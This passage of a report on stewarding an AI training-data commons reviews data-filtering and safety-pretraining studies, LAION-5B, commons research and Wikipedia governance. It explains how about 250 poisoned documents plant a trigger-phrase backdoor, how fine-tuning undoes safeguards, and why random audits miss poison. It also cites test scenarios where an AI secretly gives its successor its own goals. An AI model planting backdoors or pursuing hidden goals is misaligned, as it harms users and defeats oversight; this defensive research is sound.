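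Refusals may reduce accuracy more as models learn more. After 100 billion tokens of training, adding medical sites back improved accuracy on health and science claims by 0.6 points, compared with 2.4 points in the longer experiment. However, the longer experiment also had ten times as much text in its final phase, and the gap across the wider set of factual questions became less noticeable with more training. A larger model might also learn more from the copies that remain on other sites.

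A direct test would be to train two large models that differ only in whether their data includes sites that opted out, and then ask them about rare facts and specialist subjects. Apertus is large enough for such a test, but there is no otherwise identical model trained with the opted-out sites included. Training only on openly licensed text is even harder to test at that size, because the developer would run out of such text long before reaching the amount used to train modern models.

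## Training experiments on data that affects safety

Several teams have trained models from scratch to measure the effects of leaving out or adding particular data. Leaving out the 8% of tokens that came from sites refusing AI crawlers barely changed a small model's average test scores, but excluding a similar share of documents because of their subject can leave a model with almost no knowledge of that subject. Adding a few hundred malicious documents can give a model a hidden fault.

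### Leaving out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model that knows little about biological weapons but is otherwise normal. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, meaning research that could help someone make either a medicine or a weapon. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of documents in the main training stage by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The blocklist had about 6,000 terms, according to a summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the non-profit that co-led the work.

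Multiple-choice questions measured the result poorly, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard public test of this knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

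The more important test was whether the effect of filtering lasted. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset), and a few hundred steps of this usually undo safeguards added after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had left out. The filtering still hindered relearning after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best alternative safeguards lasted.

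O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much protection in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. The researchers expect good material to be harder to get than computing power. The biology papers they used came from a project that cost over $200,000 and are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.

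Filtering also gave no protection when a question came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models used the summary about as well as the unfiltered one did, so a model with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal handling of chosen topics, helped against this attack, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

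### Finer filters and larger models

Anthropic's published result is much weaker. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin over guessing shrank by a third. That margin was only 8.7 points to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that know the subject well. Tests of harmless knowledge showed no significant loss.

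The researchers' trouble getting labelled data matters more for a shared corpus. They had no documents already marked as harmful or harmless, so they had Anthropic's Claude write examples of both. The classifier that did best on those examples needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus. When they used it to double-check what a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge about weapons than one trained without any filtering, probably because real web pages differ too much from the invented ones. A steward who buys or builds a filter should therefore judge it by training a model on the filtered text, not by the classifier's accuracy score.

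*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering training data became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, contrary to a common worry that bigger models will learn from the few passages a filter misses. The study filtered medical content as a stand-in for dangerous content, since models this small show no real dangerous skills. It compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them.

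Removing whole documents from the training data reduced the largest model's performance on medical text as much as cutting its training computation by a factor of about 30. Removing individual tokens was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. Both effects grew with model size. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also did less damage to the model's performance on related biology, because it can remove a paragraph on vaccines from a page about farming and keep the rest.

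Filtering a subject out of training data token by token can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions on that subject, even though the model has less knowledge with which to recognise them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents learned the rule badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to recognise that a subject is unfamiliar. But it can't easily tell one unfamiliar subject from another, so a developer could not have it discuss neurology while refusing questions about infectious disease.

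Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for one such model, Evo 2, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The study was designed to test whether filtering also becomes more effective as these models get larger.

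### Teaching conduct by example

Facts about a pathogen come from a small number of documents. A model's manners come from everywhere, and removing bad examples works less well.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of web text. After the usual safety training, all of them looked nearly harmless. They differed once the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. The model trained on ordinary web text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%.

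Adding material worked better than removing it. Rewriting mildly harmful pages to explain the harm lowered the figure to 33.6%. Dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. Also placing warning tags inside harmful passages lowered it to 8.4%. Adding similar tags only after the main training left it at about 30%.

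Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the safest text also covers fewer subjects, which could have hurt the model in other ways. The gains also may not extend to every kind of attack. O'Brien and colleagues found that variants of one of the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

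In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave badly from training on text about AIs that behave badly. Such text is common on the web, from science fiction to research papers on deceptive AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own.

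| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, situations used to write the added text | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Left as found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last row shows the strongest result. The second column of figures matters because it covers situations that were absent from the added text, so the model wasn't just repeating answers from that text. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave is weaker. Choosing randomly between two options would give 50%, so a model at 45% may not have learned a clear pattern for how an AI should act. Adding bad examples had no effect in the situations that the added text didn't cover.

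Much of the benefit remained after further training. When both models had the same safety training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on the web as found. Models trained with the good examples averaged 2 to 4 points lower on seven tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues warn that choosing between two written options is far simpler than acting over a long task, and that they did not use the heavier reinforcement learning now common at large companies.

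When the good examples were added only in the last 1% of the main training, 15.2% of choices after safety training were bad, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. The steward of a commons could therefore leave the main corpus alone and publish the examples as a separate supplement. Contributors who disagree about how an AI should behave could then share their text without first settling the matter, and developers could choose between supplements.

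### When toxic text helps

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of toxic text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried to make each model polite, mainly by steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes.

| Share of 4chan text | Toxicity before steering | With weak steering | With strong steering |
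|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out ruder than the clean model but was much easier to correct by steering. Li and colleagues found that it had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which gives steering a better target. Strong steering noticeably damaged its ordinary writing, so weak steering is the fairer comparison. With weak steering, it still did better than the clean model, and its ordinary writing was barely affected. The steered models got worse again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

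The size of the benefit depends on the method of correction. Under one common training method, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, the toxicity score was 27.5 with 4chan text and 38.9 without. Under another, which trains the model to imitate good answers, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3. The models were small, and the best share of toxic text for a large model could be quite different.

To reconcile these findings with the success of filtering biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a distinction between knowledge and tendencies. A model can't describe a laboratory method that was absent from its training data, but it can be rude without special information, and it needs some idea of rudeness to avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, and the experiment by Tice and colleagues only partly fits it, because removing text about AI improved conduct somewhat. But it gives curators a reasonable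 default of removing precise hazardous facts and keeping most ugly text, preferably with labels.

### How 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user types a particular phrase. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

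The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning with 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. A larger corpus would then be harder to attack, because the attacker would need more documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. For a mix the size of Olmo 3's, it would be about 3.5 million, which somebody would probably notice. If the number needed stays near 250, a larger corpus is easier to attack, because the same 250 documents can enter through more sources.

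Random inspection is also almost useless if a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to compromise a model. The Olmo 3 mix drew on about 3.15 billion web documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be one in 12.6 million. An auditor who read a million random documents would have about an 8% chance of finding even one. This assumes that 250 would still be enough in a mix 23 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, which nobody has shown.

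Gibberish is unusually easy to plant and measure. Ordinary quality filters would probably catch many of these documents, so a real attacker would have to write more natural ones. Souly and colleagues also created a more dangerous backdoor by poisoning fine-tuning data. It made a model answer harmful questions whenever the trigger appeared, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training survives realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one that made the model switch to German.

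Getting malicious documents into the training data may be the easier part of an attack. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of the Dolma corpus, and far more than 250 documents.

### The LAION-5B case

The best-known failure of an open dataset involved LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. LAION, a non-profit, took the links from Common Crawl and says it rigorously filtered them for illegal content before release. Developers used the dataset to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

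In 2023, a researcher looking at keywords in LAION's public dataset suspected that it contained child sexual abuse material and tipped off David Thiel at the Stanford Internet Observatory (Fortune, 2023). Thiel published his findings that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). The study found 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION withdrew the dataset at once.

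The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. LAION made it with Stanford and two child-protection organisations, which supplied lists of known links and image hashes (LAION, 2024). A hash is a short code computed from a file, so LAION could find a known image without anyone looking at it. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that LAION found and removed 2,236 links.

Outsiders could find the problem because the dataset was open. Neither the first researcher nor Thiel needed LAION's permission to search it, and they could not have searched a company's private dataset in the same way. But because people had already downloaded copies, LAION could only ask them to delete the data and could not force them to. The Decoder notes that people with modified copies can clean them by comparing them with the new release, but they have to know about the release and make the effort.

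Trained models were even harder to fix. When the clean dataset appeared, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quoted Thiel calling for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abusive images. Stanford had named an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for explicit imagery, and it stayed easily available until that week, eight months after the discovery.

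LAION has since tightened access slightly. Users must agree to share contact information before downloading the English part of the cleaned research version from the hosting site Hugging Face. This wouldn't stop a determined abuser, but it would let a steward warn users if another fault is found.

Matching hashes finds only images that somebody has already reported. Detectors for new material make mistakes. Cretu and colleagues (2025) found that current detectors can't remove every picture of a child from a dataset, so filtering alone can't guarantee that a model won't produce abusive images.

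### Who makes the labels

Nearly all the filtering teams had to make their own labels, usually with help from a commercial model. Maini and colleagues trained their classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama to draw up their blocklist, and Rathi and Radford used tools built on a Google model to mark medical tokens. A commons could pay for good labels once and let everyone use them. Maini and colleagues have already released their classifier so that others can use it.

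Companies are unlikely to fill the gap. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* team, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data, partly because of competition and copyright. The information they publish is often vague. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal information but leaves detection of individual harms to future work.

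Shared labels also spread one group's judgement to every developer who uses them. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that whoever filters public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. The tools that remove weapons research from training data could also remove accounts of a massacre in a country's history. This risk is a good reason to let contributors challenge labels, and to publish the unfiltered text alongside the labels wherever the text is harmless.

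Another weakness of a shared filter is that attackers can test their documents against it before planting them. A steward should therefore treat passing the filter as only weak evidence that a document is safe, particularly if its author had access to the filter.

### What a steward cannot publish

Members of a commons need to see what its curators remove, or they can't tell careful filtering from censorship or carelessness. But a full list of removed hazardous material would gather it in one place for anyone seeking it. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, even though these covered only substitutes for the dangerous material.

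Publishing the list of removed documents would also weaken the filter. The protection in *Deep Ignorance* depends partly on attackers struggling to collect good text for fine-tuning, and the removed documents are that text. Most of them would still be on the open web, but finding and sorting them takes the most work. Old releases create the same problem, because comparing two versions of a corpus shows what the curators removed.

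*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a special marker before hazardous sentences during training instead of deleting them, so that the model keeps the knowledge but learns when to refuse. A developer can do this privately, but in a public corpus the markers would show readers where the most dangerous sentences are.

The steward can still publish a good deal. Maini and colleagues propose a "data safety report card" for every dataset, showing the distribution of safety scores and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear. A steward could add a general description of the filtering rules, the number of documents removed from each source, and the results of models trained with and without those documents. It could also tell contributors privately when a filter had excluded their pages. A small group of vetted reviewers would check individual filtering decisions, so the other members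 would have to trust these reviewers, whom they would have helped choose.

### Tracing contributions

Poisoning is a reason for more openness. Reading a random sample won't find 250 poisoned documents among billions, so a steward has to look at where documents came from. A group of new pages on recently registered sites, all containing the same odd phrase, is suspicious even if each page reads well. To spot such a group, the steward needs a record of each document's source, when the crawler collected it and how it has changed since. For wikis and other sites that anyone can edit, waiting before taking a copy would give volunteers time to undo malicious edits.

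These checks can also exclude honest contributors. Someone writing anonymously about a repressive government may have good reasons for having a new site and no public history, and a strict rule would exclude them along with attackers. A steward could accept such pages after closer review instead of requiring a name.

Good records also limit the damage when a check fails. If a source turns out to be compromised, the steward can remove all its data and tell users which releases included it. Developers who trained on those releases would still have to test their models for a backdoor, which they might not find without knowing the trigger phrase.

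## Comparative studies of which commons last

A steward has to trace sources, label hazardous text and hear complaints about its filters for as long as developers use the corpus. Researchers have compared many shared resources to find out which arrangements last. They have tested Ostrom's design principles the most, though mainly in forests, fisheries and irrigation systems.

### Forests, fisheries and canals

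Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's eight design principles. They drew 77 cases of communities managing a resource from the more detailed studies. They split three of the principles in two, making 11, and recorded which were present in each case and whether the community had succeeded. The success rates below come from their counts.

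| Principle | Cases with enough information | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 63 | 79% | 8% |
| Clear where the resource ends | 42 | 71% | 36% |
| Rules fit local conditions | 30 | 80% | 0% |
| Benefits match contributions | 22 | 92% | 10% |
| Users help change the rules | 49 | 74% | 27% |
| Somebody monitors | 63 | 76% | 14% |
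| Monitors answer to the users | 38 | 96% | 20% |
| Graduated sanctions | 36 | 65% | 25% |
| Cheap ways to resolve conflicts | 42 | 76% | 25% |
| Outside authorities respect the right to organise | 51 | 68% | 30% |
| Nested layers of organisation | 51 | 68% | 36% |

Every principle was associated with success, and all the associations except the one for nesting were statistically significant at the 5% level. By Cox and colleagues' own measure, accountable monitors had the best support. They describe two forests in Nepal that both had guards. In one, local households hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards and the users had no say, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber. If AI companies paid an auditor of AI crawlers, the auditor would be in much the same position as the second forest's guards.

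These success rates probably make the principles look better than they are. The coders judged success by whether a case's author reported good long-term management, even when their own impression differed. They left unclear outcomes blank, so the table compares clear successes with clear failures. Of the 91 studies, 60 set out to evaluate the principles, and researchers who know what features a healthy commons is supposed to have may look harder for them in a healthy one. A lot of information is also missing. Only 22 cases have data on both the outcome and whether benefits matched contributions, and researchers describing a collapsed fishery may not have asked how benefits were shared.

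Bias can also make a practice look less effective than it is. Among 95 Indian forests, those with a guard were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when their forest is already in trouble.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success. The resource had to be in good condition and its users free of serious conflict and distrust. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles, and unsuccessful cases had 4.3. Baggio and colleagues write that every case with 10 or 11 principles succeeded, but one of their tables gives success rates of 86% for irrigation and 83% for forestry.

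They then looked for combinations of principles that the successes shared. No single principle was enough for success. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits that match contributions were common in successes and rare in failures, with graduated sanctions next in importance. Only 27 cases had the complete information this analysis needs. The team tried filling the gaps by assuming that every principle with missing data was absent, and then that every one was present. This made them less confident in any one combination. They also disagreed with some of Cox and colleagues' coding. Because both teams used the same cases, the later paper is a check on the earlier one rather than independent confirmation.

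One of their findings may be useful for data. Limits on who could use the resource mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for those that stay put, such as forests. Datasets are more like the first kind, since downloaded copies are easy to pass on. The analogy is loose, but it fits the case of LAION-5B, where LAION could only ask people to delete their copies. A steward probably has more control over data before sharing it than afterwards.

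### Game servers, forums and software projects

Online communities record their own activity automatically, so researchers can study thousands of them without relying on anyone's account of how things went.

Frey and Sumner, in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2019), followed amateur servers for Minecraft, a game in which players build in a shared world. These servers have limited memory and bandwidth, attract vandals and compete for players. Administrators set rules by installing small programs, such as one that lets players lock up their belongings. Frey and Sumner contacted 370,000 servers over two years and could use 5,216 of them. Most of the others were disconnected, closed within a month or did not report their rules in full.

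The study measured a server's success by the number of players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row. The median server had one such player and lasted eight weeks. Fewer than 5% of servers ever had more than four such players. More rules were associated with success only on servers meant for larger groups.

Larger servers also used more rules that strengthen the administrator, and Frey and Sumner conclude that communities benefit from a strong leader. Their test doesn't support this, since these rules had no significant link with success on servers of any size. The servers also don't test self-government, because the administrator decides everything. Players who dislike the rules can leave, an option writers don't have once their pages are in a corpus.

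*Governing online goods* (Frey, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) counted the rules of 9,800 Minecraft servers, 67,000 Reddit communities and 45 unofficial servers for the game World of Warcraft. On all three platforms, communities that were older, larger or more active had more rules. Most of the rules were closer to advice than to strict requirements. But older communities have had more time to write rules, so the count can't show whether the rules helped them last.

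A study of 67,545 rules in 5,225 Reddit communities over more than five years found that members viewed their community's governance more favourably right after it added a rule, though the effect weakened after six months. The rules most strongly associated with favourable views dealt with who may take part, how people format and tag posts, and commercial activity. A training corpus would also need rules on membership and commercial use, but members' approval of governance does not show that a commons will last.

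A study of 253 young open-source projects in the Apache Software Foundation's incubator used software to identify rules and norms in contributors' messages, and mapped who worked with whom. The two kinds of information were related, and each helped describe a project's progress. This method could become a good way to find out which rules appear before a project takes off. So far it has shown that rules and teamwork develop together, but not that either one keeps a project going.

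### How wikis age

English Wikipedia's contributor community grew exponentially from 2004 to 2007 and then began to shrink. According to *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023), Halfaker and colleagues found in 2013 that this decline coincided with more rejections of newcomers' edits that seemed to be in good faith, after which those newcomers left.

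TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill later repeated the analysis on large wikis hosted by the company Wikia, mostly about subjects such as games and television. The researchers' own summary, Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018), gives the sample as 769 wikis, while later accounts give it as 740. The average wiki grew, levelled off and declined several years later. Hill's team has since studied Wikipedia's language editions, fan sites, open-source software and rock-climbing sites. University of Washington (2025) reports that new content on successful sites typically rises steeply, then gradually declines after five to seven years.

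A decline in new content isn't always a failure. A fan site about a finished television series eventually runs out of things to add, and its readers may still be happy with it. The decline is more of a problem for a training corpus, which needs people to keep writing about things that have changed. If most sites pass their peak within seven years, a steward would have to keep signing up younger ones to maintain a steady supply, rather than rely on a fixed set.

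The link between rejected edits and departing newcomers also suggests that quality control can drive contributors away. Wikis need to reject some edits to remove spam and vandalism, but strict entry rules can do harm too. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) reports evidence of this from Wikia wikis that made people register. Strict checks against data poisoning could likewise discourage new contributors to a data commons.

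### Who ends up in charge

Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that democratic organisations come under the control of a small group as they grow, which he called the "iron law of oligarchy". Shaw and Hill tested this on wikis in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014). They took the top 1% of 76,473 Wikia wikis by number of contributors and removed those with faulty data, which left 683. They examined each wiki's records week by week up to April 2010.

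Allowing for how busy a wiki was, Shaw and Hill estimate that when its number of contributors doubled, its odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week fell by about 14%. They also estimate that administrators made about 2% more edits to pages about the wiki's rules and undid about 3% more edits by experienced contributors. For these last two changes, the paper's text gives increases of 3% and 5% for each 1% rise in contributors, but the coefficients in its table imply about 0.03% and 0.05%. Shaw and Hill say the two changes come to a fraction of an edit per week on a typical wiki.

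The evidence that early leaders keep their positions is therefore better than the evidence that they abuse them. Seattle Wiki, for example, appointed no administrators between late 2005 and 2010, while its membership kept growing. But an administrator who undoes an experienced contributor's edit may be right to do so. All 683 wikis were large, so the study can't show whether concentrated power helps or harms a wiki's chances of lasting. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper for Wikipedia's volunteers, lists a core of committed early participants among the traits that distinguish growing projects. The people a new commons most needs at the start may later refuse to share control.

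### What runs short in a shared dataset

Linåker and Runeson (2022), in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, applied Ostrom's principles to three data-sharing projects. In one, the Swedish Public Employment Service shares job advertisements and lists of skills. Another shares road images for self-driving vehicles, and the third shares alarm data from a research facility's control systems.

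They conclude that maintenance labour is the scarce resource in each, because every new user may bring questions, corrections and requests. Linåker and Runeson cite Schweik and English's *Internet Success*, a 2012 book on open-source software, which makes the related point that the main task there is to create something together rather than to prevent overuse.

This changes the purpose of some of the principles. In a fishery, rules that match benefits to contributions mostly limit use, but in a data commons they have to encourage people to contribute. Operators monitor use and impose sanctions through the platform. The Swedish employment service, for example, can require access keys, see how heavily each user draws on its data, and withdraw a key. Contributors can withhold data or leave, which gives them some power over the platform.

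Linåker and Runeson also list ways to reassure companies that fear helping a rival. A company might share only older data, leave the data unprocessed, remove detail, or restrict access to members. Newspapers unwilling to give today's articles to a shared corpus might agree to contribute them after a year or two.

The paper shows how the principles could apply to data, but it doesn't test whether they work. It includes no failed projects for comparison, and the three it covers are all small. The platform's operator also has the final say over the rules, so the projects are only partly self-governed.

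*Polycentric Information Commons* (Mindel, 2018) proposes a theory for open online systems. "Polycentric" means that several overlapping groups make decisions, with no single authority in charge of everything. The theory lists five threats: free-riding, congestion, pollution, violation and rebellion. A training corpus could face all five. Developers may take text and give nothing back, crawlers may overload servers, attackers may plant documents, companies may break the terms on which people shared their work, and contributors may withdraw together in protest.

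Mindel proposes four remedies: controlling the boundaries, adapting rules in small steps, sharing accountability, and recognising the people who provide the resource. Mindel tested part of the theory in a quantitative study of open collaboration and found that polycentric governance shortened the time that bad information stayed up.

That would help a corpus too. If a crawler visits a page at a random moment once every 30 days, it has a 10% chance of copying a malicious edit that stays up for three days, but only a 0.4% chance if volunteers remove the edit within three hours. This wouldn't stop an attacker who knew when the crawler was coming.

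### Millions of owners and a few large users

The largest wiki in Shaw and Hill's sample had 68,222 contributors, and the median had 218. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covers 33.1 million registered domains, nearly 500 times the number of contributors to that largest wiki. Cox and colleagues couldn't say whether the principles work in very large systems, because they had not studied any. They thought it plausible that several of the principles would, including matching benefits to contributions and giving users a say in the rules, but they cited other researchers who doubt it.

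Online communities differ from the ones Ostrom studied in more than size. Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons* points out that Ostrom's communities were stable and fairly equal. People farmed the same plots for years beside the same neighbours, and expected their grandchildren to inherit the land. Ostrom had also chosen these communities because they had lasted. Members of online communities are scattered, often anonymous and committed to very different degrees. Website owners whose pages end up in a corpus have even less in common because, unlike wiki editors, they didn't decide to join.

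The AI companies that use the data are few and powerful. According to Cox and colleagues, Singleton and Taylor argue that the successful commons Ostrom studied depended on a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". An irrigator who takes too much water this year will need the neighbours' help with the canal next year, but a developer that already has a copy of the corpus needs the other members much less.

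For example, suppose new material from the corpus is worth 2 a year to a developer, starting next year, and the developer values each year at 80% of the one before. Future access is then worth 1.6 + 1.28 + 1.02 and so on, or 8 in total. A developer who could gain 5 by breaking the rules would lose more than that if the steward cut off access. But if other sources can replace three quarters of the corpus's value, future access is worth only 2, and the same developer would gain more than it lost by breaking the rules.

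The Community Data Science Collective therefore argues that Ostrom's principles need revising for online use, to deal openly with unequal power and with people who have reasons to attack the system. It does not say what the new principles would be. One way to make large users of a training corpus vulnerable again would be to require a deposit. In the example, a developer who broke the rules would lose a deposit of 4 as well as future access, a total loss of 6, and so would do better to comply. But a developer with good alternatives might refuse to pay the deposit.

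Power inside the organisation needs limits as well. For nearly a decade, a small group of far-right administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia, distorted its history articles and banned people who objected. Kharazian, Hill and Starbird interviewed 15 people to find out why this had not happened to Serbian Wikipedia, an equally attractive target. According to the Community Data Science Collective, the Croatian edition had made it harder for newcomers to reach positions of authority and had relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. The study compares only two editions and relies on people's recollections. But a corpus with the same weaknesses could let a few insiders approve planted or slanted text, and filtering would not stop them if they controlled the filters.

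### Whether nesting solves the problem

Supporters of Ostrom's approach can reply that 33 million site owners never need to meet, because nested organisation lets small groups send delegates to a larger body. A forum could join an association of forums and let it deal with AI companies. The web already has some of these middle layers, including the platforms whose default settings account for many AI opt-outs. A study of five Wikipedia language editions over nearly 20 years suggests that local and common rules can coexist. The editions' rule sets grew more distinct, but editors concentrated their rule edits on the rules that the editions shared.

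Nesting had the weakest support of all the principles in Cox and colleagues' review. This shouldn't count heavily against using it for training data, because a corpus drawn from millions of sites would be very hard to govern without a higher layer, though a single village forest may have little need for one.

A more serious difficulty is that nesting reduces the number of negotiators without making them more equal. If 20 associations each negotiate alone, a developer can still play them off against each other, and the smaller ones may accept poor terms. To prevent this, the associations would have to agree in advance to withhold new material together, and each would be tempted to make a private deal instead.

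Relying on delegates also brings back the problem of oligarchy. The people who set up a federation will know the developers, the contracts and the filters better than anyone who joins later, and Shaw and Hill's study of wikis suggests these founders will be slow to share authority. Fixed terms and a written procedure for removing delegates would be much easier to adopt when the federation is founded, before anyone has a position to defend.

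## Wikimedia as a case of commons governance at internet scale

Wikipedia already has much of what a federation of website owners would need, including elected officials with fixed terms and written procedures for removing them. About 250,000 volunteers contribute each month to its 67 million articles in some 300 languages, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026). The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers. AI companies use the articles heavily, so Wikipedia is also a test of how a self-governing community copes with powerful users outside it.

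### How editors settle a dispute

Suppose someone changes the death toll in an English Wikipedia article about a battle. Anyone can edit most pages, and changes usually appear at once, though only established accounts can edit the most contentious pages. Another editor who thinks the new figure is wrong can undo the change with a click. The two are then supposed to stop editing and discuss it on the article's talk page, where the better argument is the one that fits Wikipedia's policies, such as the requirement for a reliable published source.

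Wikipedia editors who disagree about an article can invite other editors to comment, usually for 30 days, after which an uninvolved editor sums up what the group decided. The three-revert rule limits each editor to three reversals on a page in 24 hours. If editors break it, administrators, who are volunteers approved by other editors, can block an account or lock the page, but they have no special say over its content. The hardest cases go to the Arbitration Committee, which editors elect to rule on people's conduct but not on the content of articles.

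Sanctions usually start with a warning and escalate to short blocks, longer blocks, bans from particular subjects and finally a ban from the whole site. In 2026 editors banned Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, after he tried to recruit his followers to help change its rules. Britta Gustafson, an editor since 2001, argued in Techdirt that Sanger was free to propose the changes but had broken rules that keep discussions fair. Gustafson is defending her own community, and Sanger's supporters could see the ban as insiders protecting their position.

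Each language edition makes its own rules. The German edition holds back most newcomers' edits until an experienced editor has checked them, while the English edition does this only on selected pages. The Foundation controls the software, the trademarks and the money, and can ban someone from every edition, but it normally leaves articles and everyday discipline to the editors. In 2019 it banned an English Wikipedia administrator for a year without going through the Arbitration Committee. About 20 administrators resigned in protest, and the committee later lifted the ban.

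| Design principle | How Wikipedia meets it | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Policies define what belongs in an article and who may edit it | Anyone may copy the articles, so there is no boundary around use |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Each language edition writes its own | Heavy users owe nothing extra |
| Those under the rules can help change them | Any editor can propose a change | Newcomers rarely know the rules well enough to win |
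| Outside authorities respect the community's rights | The Foundation rarely intervenes | It owns the servers and can overrule editors |
| Monitoring | Every edit is public, and volunteers and software check for vandalism | Nobody can see how an AI company uses a copy |
| Graduated sanctions | Warnings, blocks and bans | They don't reach a company that omits credit |
| Cheap ways to resolve conflicts | Talk pages and requests for comment are free | Long disputes favour people with spare time |
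| Nested layers | Groups of editors, language editions and the Foundation | Insiders can capture a small edition, as happened in Croatian |

The principles are a good fit for the people who write Wikipedia but a poor fit for the companies that use it, because those companies can take all its content without needing the editors' goodwill.

### How the rules grew

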